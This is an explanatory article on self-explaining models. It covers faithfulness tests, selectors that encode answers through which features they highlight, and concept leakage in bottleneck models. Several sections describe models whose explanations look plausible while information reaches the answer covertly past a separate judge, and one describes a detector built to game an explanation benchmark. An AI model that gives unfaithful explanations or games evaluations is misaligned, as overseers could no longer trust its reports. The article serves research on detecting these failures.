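# When training a model to explain itself changes what the model learns

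## How an explanation becomes part of training

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model trained to produce an explanation as well as an answer. For example, a medical image classifier may mark the region that supports its diagnosis, and a language model may write out its reasoning before answering. People want these explanations as evidence of how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check whether the marked region contains anything relevant, and an engineer can look for factors that should not have influenced the answer.

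Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. If the explanation counts towards the loss, or if the answer depends on it, these adjustments can change both the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe and what the explanation's words or marks mean. The explanation may then look right while the model reaches its answer some other way.

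### The case for building the explanation in

A post-hoc explanation does not change the model. Someone trains a model for accuracy, freezes it, and then applies a separate explanation method, such as fitting a simpler model that imitates it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A perfectly accurate imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any imitation that people need as an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the original in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

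Rudin's stronger point is that an imitation can misdescribe how a model works even when their predictions agree. In the re-arrest data she worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation that uses race can predict the outputs of a model that makes no explicit use of it. A judge who read the explanation "predicted to be arrested because they are black" would be misinformed about how that model made its prediction.

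Rudin proposes restricting the model's form so that people can read the model itself. Her example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 input factors. Anyone who follows the three rules reproduces the model's computation exactly.

Rudin's argument is a good reason to make the explanation part of the model, but a neural network that explains itself lacks the guarantee that comes with a rule list. Behind the marked region or the written reason there are still millions or billions of parameters that nobody reads. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort such networks into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or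 rules. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

### The objective

Rudin's rule lists minimise the fraction of wrong answers plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the procedure gives up one percentage point of training accuracy to get rid of one rule. Most training for explanation has the same shape:

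$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term falls as the answers improve, the second falls as the explanation gets closer to what the developers want, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) splits the second term into a comparison with explanations that people supplied and a regulariser, which favours some explanations (shorter ones, say) without reference to any human example. Some papers write the formula as a weighted average. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for models that write reasons, adding α times the task loss to (1 − α) times the loss on the text. Dividing by α gives λ = (1 − α)/α, so the paper's setting of α = 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 1.

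λ can also be zero. A language model whose reward depends only on its final answers has no explanation term at all, yet training still shapes its reasoning text, because the text affects the answer.

The formula doesn't measure whether the explanation accurately describes the computation. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss are equally good solutions, even if the explanation describes one of them correctly and the other not at all. How easily training can reach a solution that the explanation doesn't describe depends a good deal on where the explanation is placed relative to the answer. Let x be the input, e the explanation and y the answer.

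In one arrangement, the model produces an explanation e = g(x) from the input x, then computes the answer y = f(e) from the explanation alone. For example, a selector picks a few words or pixels and a predictor answers using only those. Or one network predicts a list of concepts, such as "has wings" and "has a red breast", and another names the bird from the list. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, is a looser case because the model also uses the question, so y = f(x, e). It can therefore reach the answer without relying on the text.

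Other models produce the explanation alongside the answer, as with written reasons and a model's reports on its own behaviour. The explanation may depend on the input alone, which Hase and colleagues call "reasoning", or on both the input and the answer, which they call "rationalizing". In both cases, the answer does not depend on the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the decision process ("explanatory" faithfulness) from whether the answer causally depends on the explanation. Any explanation can be assessed for explanatory faithfulness, but the answer can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes before it.

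In the remaining arrangement, researchers extract an explanation from the model's workings instead of having the model output one. They may use attention weights, which show how heavily the network draws on each word, or a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. Training then adds a penalty based on this explanation. One of the penalties in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study on pictures of clothing, grows with the share of the saliency map that falls outside the garment.

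### What training can change

Rudin recounts the case of a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears in the image when the hospital used a portable machine. Suppose that developers retrain such a network to explain itself. Three different things might happen:

- The model's behaviour changes: it stops reporting pneumonia in healthy patients whose X-ray carries the word.
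- Its internal computation changes: it gives the same diagnoses as before but now derives them from the lung tissue.
- The meaning of the explanation's symbols changes: a mark in the top left corner, which used to mean "this region mattered", now stands for "pneumonia", whatever the corner contains.

An ordinary accuracy test on suitable images would detect the first change. The second change is often the purpose of the training, but the model's answers on familiar images cannot confirm it. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many evaluations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the second change violates this assumption. The third change is the most awkward for a reader because the mark looks the same as before.

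Even without training, asking a language model to explain itself may influence its decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026).

### Faithfulness, plausibility and information

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words and rejecting the others, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

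Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot supply correct examples of faithful explanations, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. So when the second term of the objective trains a model to match human highlights or human reasons, it trains for plausibility. Faithfulness may also rise if the model comes to work the way the people did, but the loss does not measure whether this happens. They also doubt that strictly faithful explanations exist, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree. This somewhat weakens Rudin's first argument, because an imitation that errs in places can still be good enough for some uses.

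Part of the trouble with trained explanations is a matter of where information travels, and mutual information measures it. I(A;B) is the number of bits that knowing A tells one about B:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Take film reviews, half of them positive, and a model that highlights either the first or the last word of each.

If the model highlights the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, the position of the highlight carries 1 bit about the answer, which is all the information the answer contains. If it instead highlights the first word in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, the position carries 0 bits.

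A model that follows the first pattern in 90% of the reviews of each kind falls in between, at 0.53 bits. A good highlight should be informative about the answer, but the information may lie in the highlighted word or in the choice of where to highlight, and we can't tell which from a single figure that combines the two.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes one thing and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy have a model reject a job applicant, ask it for the smallest edit to the CV that would reverse the decision, and submit the edited CV in a fresh session. In their example, the model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science, and the decision was reversed. Other experiments change the explanation,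 for example by inserting a mistake into a chain of thought, or change the model itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and check whether the answer changes.

The weakness of this method is the altered input. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, or may refuse to answer because the text now looks odd.

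For selections, a second option is to train the judge separately. A predictor trained alongside the selector can learn any code that develops between them, so its accuracy proves little about the highlighted content. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) therefore train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs where a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. A random mask carries no information about the answer, so the evaluator can learn only from the visible content. The selector's choices then score well only if this evaluator can predict the answer from them. An earlier method instead retrains a fresh predictor on the selector's own output, but that predictor can learn the code too. In practice, EVAL-X is an approximation because it must handle every possible subset of the input.

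Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions, regardless of the mechanism that produced them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation's precision is the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers. To check the method, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also found that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

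Since an observer can often guess the answer without help, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count only the improvement, as a share of the improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises the observer's prediction accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough that all five observing models made the wrong prediction.

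Finally, some tests check whether the explanation gives the answer away. An explanation that says "The answer is C" makes a model perfectly predictable on that question but explains nothing. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage and correct for it. They sort explanations by whether an observer can guess the answer from the explanation alone, measure the gain in predictability within each group, and average the two groups with equal weight. For example, if predictability rises by 10 points with 900 leaking explanations and falls by 2 points with 100 others, the plain average is a gain of 8.8 points, but the corrected average is 4. Leakage is not a fault in itself, since human explanations leak by the same measure about 85% of the time in one of their two datasets and 97% in the other. But when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the corrected score.

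### Do the tests reach the computation?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests of written explanations do not measure faithfulness. The tests alter a model's input text and compare the resulting outputs. A model could pass by producing its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways that happen to agree. They call this kind of self-consistency "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness".

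They also ran the existing tests side by side on 11 open models. For Llama 2 7B, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of that spread arises because a few tests examine reasons written after the answer, while others examine a chain of thought written before it. But among the chain-of-thought tests alone, the range is still 1% to 58%.

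Identifying which of the disagreeing tests are wrong requires explanations whose faithfulness is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edit two copies of a model so that both deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it now has Berlin as the capital and the other because it has London. A working test should give a higher score to the reason that matches the copy being tested. All seven tests they tried often failed to beat chance. The main experiments put the new fact in the prompt and use explanations written to match it, so the result depends on the model having used that fact. Even so, it is hard to put much weight on a pass in any of these tests alone.

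Evidence that an explanation is unfaithful is less vulnerable to the objection. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé show GPT-4 citing a hotel review's very positive language as evidence that the review is genuine, and also as evidence that it is fake. A reason that supports both answers equally well cannot have decided between them, and we can see that without examining the model's internals. The simulatability results also stand if read as findings about whether people or other models can predict the model's behaviour. The objection applies least to tests that examine the model's internals, such as the unlearning of reasoning steps, or *NeuroFaith* (2025), in which Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues check whether the concepts in an explanation influence the prediction internally. None of this has settled the matter, and a thesis of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding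 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

The objection has a further consequence for trained explanations, because a consistency score is easy to compute and developers can use it as the second term of the objective. A model optimised for this test may pass it without becoming more faithful. Zhao and Daumé trained models on their own consistency score, but they judged the outcome by training a student model on the explanations and checking how well it predicted the original model's answers to new questions.

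## Highlighting part of the input: how the choice of highlight can carry the answer

The most direct way to tie an explanation to an answer is to have a selector highlight part of the input and give the predictor only that part. The highlight may still not contain the evidence for the answer, because the selector reads the whole input before choosing. Its choice of what to highlight can itself reveal the answer to the predictor, which is called encoding.

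### How the two parts learn

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola brought this design to neural text models in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They used beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately, and trained a model to predict a rating from a short extract of the review, without giving it examples of good extracts.

In each training step, the selector reads the full review and gives every word a probability of being shown. The program picks words at random using these probabilities and masks the rest, and the predictor computes its answer from the words that remain. Training then adjusts the predictor to make the correct answer more probable given such extracts, and adjusts the selector to favour choices that led to good answers with few words.

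Showing a word is a yes-or-no choice, so the usual method of following the slope of the loss does not work for the selector. Later systems differ mainly in how they get round this. L2X draws a fixed number k of features from a smoothed distribution that does have a slope. INVASE flips a separate weighted coin for each feature and uses a technique from reinforcement learning, so the number of features can vary from one input to the next. Jethani and colleagues show that both methods solve versions of one problem:

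$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s);\theta)-\lambda\,|s|\big]$$

Here s is the mask, a string of ones and zeros marking which features to show, and m(x,s) is the input with the other features blanked out. The first term is the log-likelihood, which rises as the predictor gives the correct label y a higher probability. The second term subtracts λ for each feature shown. (L2X instead sets a hard limit k on the number of features.) With the sign reversed, the objective is the familiar sum of a task loss and an explanation loss.

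The maximum is over the selector's parameters β and the predictor's parameters θ together. This joint training lets the predictor adapt to whatever the selector sends, including a code.

### A single black pixel

Jethani and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that the selector shows at most one feature at the optimum if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and every extra feature shown adds a penalty.

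The proof is a counting argument. With D features, there are D masks that show exactly one feature. If there are K ≤ D classes, the selector can work out the class from the full input and reserve a different one of these masks for each class. The predictor learns which mask stands for which class and is then always right, so showing more features would only increase the penalty for showing features.

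For example, suppose each picture has four pixels and belongs to one of three equally common classes. The first three pixels are always black. The fourth is white, light grey or dark grey, and its shade determines the class. A selector that highlights the evidence for the class would always show the fourth pixel. But suppose the selector shows pixel 1 when the fourth is white, pixel 2 when it is light grey and pixel 3 when it is dark grey. A person looking at the explanation sees one black pixel every time. The predictor trained alongside this selector scores 100%, because the position of the shown pixel identifies the class. A separately trained judge, which learned from pictures with pixels hidden at random, scores 33%, the same as guessing, because these pixels are black in all three classes.

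The objective does not favour the honest selector here, because both selectors allow perfect answers and both show one pixel. A code that shows nothing for white, pixel 1 for light grey and pixel 2 for dark grey scores better than either, since it lowers the average penalty from λ to two thirds of λ. If the class depended on several pixels together, an honest highlight would have to show them all, but the code would still need at most one.

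The result was very similar on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to show a single pixel out of 784, and it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. EVAL-X, their evaluation model trained on random masks, classified 11.4% correctly from the same pixels, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

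Even a small highlight has enough capacity for such codes. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes 3.3. Highlighting two pixels allows more than 300,000 different masks. Jethani and colleagues prove that the extra capacity can also convey uncertainty when the input leaves the label in doubt. For example, one mask might stand for "probably a 4, possibly a 9".

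The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every image, which looks more like poor optimisation than a code for the answer. The lemma also restricts only the size of the highlight, so if one feature determines the answer, showing it is a good solution.

### Features that decide which other features matter

A highlight that shows relevant evidence but leaves out part of it is harder to catch than one that shows an isolated background pixel. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the heart image for the first group and the X-ray for the second, and never show troponin. The predictor can infer the troponin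 result from the type of image it receives, but a doctor who reads the highlights would conclude that troponin played no part in the prediction.

Lemma 2 shows that this omission improves the joint objective. Suppose a decision tree produces the label, with a different set of features at the end of each branch. One selector shows every feature along the relevant branch, and another shows only the features at its end. Since each branch has its own set, the set identifies the branch, and the predictor does equally well with either selector. The second selector shows fewer features, so its penalty is smaller. The optimal selector therefore leaves out features that serve only to choose the branch.

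Jethani and colleagues checked this on artificial data. Each input was eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh decided which formula produced the label, so the eleventh number mattered in every case. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the formulas, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

Lemma 2 needs each branch to have its own set of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) removes this condition and considers "switch features", which affect the answer only through the range their value falls into. In one example, a shop sells ice cream when the temperature is at least 25°C and not otherwise. INVASE and L2X replace hidden values with zero, and the predictor can learn that a zero means a cold day. The selector then hides the temperature on all cold days and shows it on warm ones. The predictions stay as good as before and the highlights get shorter, so this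 scores better on the objective than always showing the temperature.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that, even when a feature matters for every input, the selector can hide it at least as often as the feature falls into its most common range. If 70% of days are cold, for example, the selector can hide the temperature on 70% of days without any loss of accuracy. They stress that such a solution exists but that training may not find it.

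In experiments by Ellinson and colleagues, selectors often missed the switch feature. According to the theory, a selector can miss it half the time when the two ranges are equally likely. INVASE identified it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all the important features in these tests. When the researchers corrected the switch feature by hand, that figure rose to at least 99.8%, so the switch feature accounted for nearly everything INVASE had missed.

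### Codes made of words

A selector has more ways to encode the answer in text than in pixels, because it can use punctuation and common words as well as positions. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term degeneration for cases where the two parts cooperate so well that the highlight no longer has to mean anything. For example, the selector might mark a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. In a review the paper shows of a beer that "looks pretty gross", one selector picked a full stop with the word "looks", and then the word "no" twice.

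That selector came from a version in which a classifier first predicts the label from the full text and the selector then uses this prediction to choose words. Yu and colleagues introduced it to improve accuracy, and it did. From about eight words of a review, the predictor reached 87.0%, practically the same as the 87.1% of a model given the full text. But a model that read only the leftover words reached 85.8%, while the words left over from a random highlight gave no more than 83.1%. The selector had left nearly all the evidence out of the highlight and was conveying the label through its choice of words.

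Their remedy adds a third player, a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the leftover words. Training penalizes the selector unless these words are worse than the highlight, by a set margin, at predicting the label. With the penalty, accuracy from the highlight fell slightly to 85.3%, and accuracy from the leftover words fell to 73.6%. People who read only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the design of Lei and colleagues (chance is 50%). So the highlight still leaves out some evidence, though much less than before.

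Holvoet's master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), set out to show that a selector can pass the answer to the predictor in code, through its choice of highlight. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim. This is close to impossible without the claim, and a model that saw only the text reached 53%. Holvoet penalised the selector for showing any word of the claim. The selector showed none, but the predictor still reached 82%. A separate judge that read the same highlights scored 49%.

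The judge had trained on full inputs, so unfamiliarity with fragments could explain part of its poor result. But it did well on the highlights of the best models without the penalty, scoring 84% when they showed 10% of the text and 81% when they showed 20%. Holvoet's more worrying finding is that, without the penalty, the share of the claim that the selector showed ranged from 2% to 94% between runs that differed only in their random starting values. Nobody had pushed these models towards a code, yet some runs that showed 2% to 4% of the claim still scored 75% to 77% on test data.

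Joint training can also settle on a bad highlight that is not a code. Suppose that early in training, the selector for a beer's appearance happens to show mostly the sentence about smell. The predictor learns to use smell, which correlates with appearance because good beers tend to be good in several ways, but it learns nothing about descriptions of colour and foam. If the selector then switches to the sentence about appearance, the predictor predicts poorly, the loss rises, and training pushes the selector back to smell. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this lock-in. Such a highlight may be faithful, since the predictor does use the smell sentence, but the model is stuck with worse evidence than the review contains.

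The selector can even create a correlation that the data lack, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025). Suppose the word "bottle" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the selector happens to pick it more often from positive ones. "Bottle" then predicts a positive label in the extracts, which are the predictor's only input. The predictor learns this correlation, and its success reinforces the selector's choice. Cleaning the dataset would not help, because the correlation arises during training.

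These problems bear on the hope that such models can resist misleading text added to the input by an attacker. The predictor sees only an extract, so the added text should do no harm as long as the selector leaves it out. Chen, He and colleagues tested this on five tasks in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022). They found that selecting first could protect the predictor, but the protection was weak where the selector was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training the selector on human highlights did not reliably help. This makes sense, because the selector is itself a neural network that reads the full input, including the added text.

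### Why retraining a judge misses the code

To detect encoding, we need a judge that can read the highlighted content but not the code. A model trained only on full inputs can be unreliable in this role, because most of a masked input is missing and the model was never trained on anything like it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show how misleading such tests can be in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. One popular score measures how much a model's confidence drops when someone removes the highlighted words. They added a detector that checks whether words are missing and, if so, sets the model's confidence to whatever earns a high score. On film reviews, this raised the score of randomly chosen highlights from 0.01 to 0.65 without changing the highlights or the model's predictions on normal reviews. The best of the ordinary highlighting methods scored 0.38.

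Retraining a new judge on the masked inputs, as in a test called ROAR, makes such inputs familiar to the judge but doesn't stop it from learning the code. In the example with four pixels, every training picture of the first class would show only pixel 1, every picture of the second would show only pixel 2, and so on, so the new judge would soon score 100%. Training from scratch doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the masked data as well as in the old predictor's parameters.

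*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proves that scoring a highlight by what it leaves behind also fails. Under this method, the judge reads the input with the highlighted features removed, and the highlight scores better the less the judge can tell about the answer. The counterexample has three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The answer equals a nine times out of ten when c is 1, and b nine times out of ten when c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and it never shows c. This leaves c and the coin that doesn't matter, which together give no information about the answer. The highlight therefore gets the best possible score while hiding c, which determines whether a or b matters.

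The complement predictor of Yu and colleagues also reads only the unhighlighted part of the input, so it would miss this problem too.

### Judges trained on random masks

EVAL-X is trained on random masks, so it can't learn to read the answer from the choice of mask, but it has to handle every subset of the features. To test how well it does this, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models on their artificial data, one for each subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models.

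They then turned the test into a training method, REAL-X. The predictor trains on random masks only, and the selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. The predictor never adapts to the selector. To make sure that any improvement came from this change, they also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation but joint training. On the handwritten digits:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
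|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X also selected the deciding eleventh number in 100% of cases on the artificial data. The tradeoff was that it selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. The radiologists judged the content of the highlights, so their rankings support the EVAL-X scores but don't show whether the predictor used that content as a radiologist would.

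Holvoet tried a milder fix that keeps joint training but adds a penalty when the predictor disagrees with the separate judge about the same highlight. Among the best models that showed 20% of the text, the accuracy gap between predictor and judge shrank from 7 percentage points to 1, but among those that showed 10%, it grew from 3 to 12.

EVAL-X can't decode an answer from the positions of the highlighted words, but it still responds to the words themselves, which the selector chooses. Hsia and colleagues built highlights using only the model's predicted label. If the model predicted that a film review was negative, they highlighted the words in it that occur most disproportionately in negative reviews. With ten words, EVAL-X recovered the true label in 83.7% of cases, and with a hundred words in about 92%, as often as the model itself. Someone with access to EVAL-X's parameters needs only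 one word, chosen to make it give the desired answer.

A high EVAL-X score can't show that these highlights explain the model's prediction, because they were computed without looking at how the model reached it. The judge still responds correctly to words typical of negative reviews, since those words do support the label "negative".

The three-coin example has the same weakness, without any deliberate gaming. A judge that sees only that a is 1 gives the answer 1 a probability of 70%, because a matters only half the time. But its guess is right 90% of the time, because the selector shows a only when a matters. If the selector honestly showed a every time, the judge would be right 70% of the time. On EVAL-X's measure, log-likelihood, the concealing highlight scores −0.44, which is better than the honest one's −0.61.

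Showing the relevant coin together with c would do better than either, at −0.33. More generally, Puli and colleagues prove that the highlight EVAL-X scores best is never an encoding one, but this guarantee holds only if the size of the highlight is not limited. When they restricted REAL-X to a single input on data of this kind, it made the concealing choice in at least 80% of cases. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, where a patch of colour determined which of two animals mattered, it did so for every image. People want short highlights because they are easy to read, so highlight size will often be limited in practice.

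### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a formal definition of encoding that covers the black pixel and the hidden coin alike. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly this set. A selector encodes if, for some of the highlights it produces,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

The selector's choice of which values to show can tell us more about the answer than the values alone. In the four-pixel example, we can't tell the class from pixel 1 being black, but we can tell it from the selector's choice of pixel 1. In the coin example, if we know that a is 1, the probability that the answer is 1 is 70%. If we also know that the selector chose a, it rises to 90%. Concept leakage and label leakage are related problems in other kinds of explanation.

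If a selector doesn't encode, the reader can see in the highlight everything relevant to the answer that the selector used to make its choice.

The definition also gives a way to measure encoding. Puli and colleagues compute the mutual information between E_v and the answer, given the values shown, and average it over the highlights. The average is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus α times this average. They prove that for a large enough α, every honest highlight scores above every encoding one, and they used α = 20. In the coin example, the mutual information for the concealing highlight is about 0.10 nats, so its score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below the honest highlight's −0.61.

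In practice, both parts of the score come from trained models, which make errors. A large α multiplies those errors and may penalize a highlight that doesn't encode the answer, while a small α may fail to rule out one that does.

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to find encoding in Llama 3, which had never been trained as a selector. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and all the words it had relied on, but in more than 70% of cases it named the adjective that applied to the film and left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective to use.

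If the labels come from the data, STRIPE-X and EVAL-X test whether a highlight explains the data. Puli and colleagues point out that to explain a model, one should use the model's own predictions as the labels.

### Hiding the mask itself

REAL-X gives up joint training, with the drawback that its predictor must handle every possible subset of the features. *Hide&Seek* keeps joint training and tries to remove the signal that makes a code possible. When INVASE replaces a feature with a zero, the predictor can detect that the feature is missing. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace it with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the dataset. For example, a hidden temperature of 28°C might become 14°C, which looks like any other temperature.

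The method also replaces the yes-or-no choice with a proportion. For each feature j, the selector outputs a number m_j between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where x_j is the true value and x̂_j the random one. This formula has a slope, so ordinary training works. It took five seconds on a task that took INVASE 79 minutes. The charge for showing features starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which gives the predictor a chance to find the useful features before the pressure for short highlights sets in.

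On the artificial data with a switch feature, *Hide&Seek* identified that feature in 100% of cases (the median over 20 runs). It still did so in more than 99% of cases with a correlation of 0.9 between all features, even though correlations could in theory reveal which values had been replaced. For example, if a person's height and weight no longer fit together, one of them is probably a random draw.

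Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of the method, where each feature is either fully shown or fully hidden, and hidden features are replaced with values that fit the visible ones. Even this claim looks too strong, because the argument treats the set of hidden features as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after reading the input. They make the same point about a variant of their method. For example, a feature might be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, unrelated to a yes-or-no answer. The selector could show the feature when it matches the answer and hide it otherwise. Half of the random replacements for the hidden values will also match, so the predictor receives a value that agrees with the answer 75% of the time. With eleven such features, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

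Training does not seem to have produced this trick on the artificial data, where only 3% to 4% of the features that *Hide&Seek* selected in the switch tests were irrelevant. The results were weaker on real credit card records with strongly correlated features and artificial labels. In the three tests with a switch feature, *Hide&Seek* found 87% to 96% of the important features, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In one of the tests without a switch feature, it found only 67% of the important features, while INVASE, the method with the known leak, found them all.

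## Concept bottlenecks: how extra information enters the concepts

A concept bottleneck model explains its answers with scores for concepts that people named in advance, such as "has black wings". An encoder computes the scores from the input, and a predictor computes the answer from the scores alone. The model shows every concept, so unlike a selector, it can't encode the answer in the choice of what to show. But each score is a number with many decimal places, while a concept that is either present or absent needs only one bit. The extra precision can carry other information to the predictor, which is called concept leakage.

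### The model and three ways to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one output per concept and adding a loss that trains each output to predict its concept. People supply the true concept labels c for the training data. The encoder g computes concept scores ĉ = g(x) from the input x, and the predictor f computes the answer f(ĉ) from those scores. L_C measures the error in the concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the answer.

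Independent training fits the two parts separately, both on the true labels:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum L_C(g(x),c)\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum L_Y(f(c),y)$$

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)),y)$$

Joint training fits both at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum\big[L_Y(f(g(x)),y)+\lambda L_C(g(x),c)\big]$$

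Errors in the answer change the encoder only in joint training. Koh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model can refine its version of the concepts to predict better.

They tested the design on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-ray models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the bird models used 112 attributes to identify 200 species. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network without the concept loss misidentified 17.5%. All three bottleneck models got about 97% of the concepts right, so joint training seemed to improve the answers without making the explanation worse.

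The main attraction of the design is that a person can intervene on a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can replace the bone-spur score with the correct value, and the predictor recomputes the grade. In a simulation that took its corrections from the true labels, correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird predictors from sequential and joint training use logits, which are unbounded scores that a function can convert into probabilities. A logit has no correct value, so to intervene, Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training.

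Interventions failed in one of the researchers' own models. When they trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 and replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly.

### One bit hidden in a correct concept

For example, suppose two species are equally common and both have black wings. Knowing that the wings are black then gives no information about the species, so I(C;Y) = 0 bits. An encoder gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second. Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the predictor can identify the species from the score, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species.

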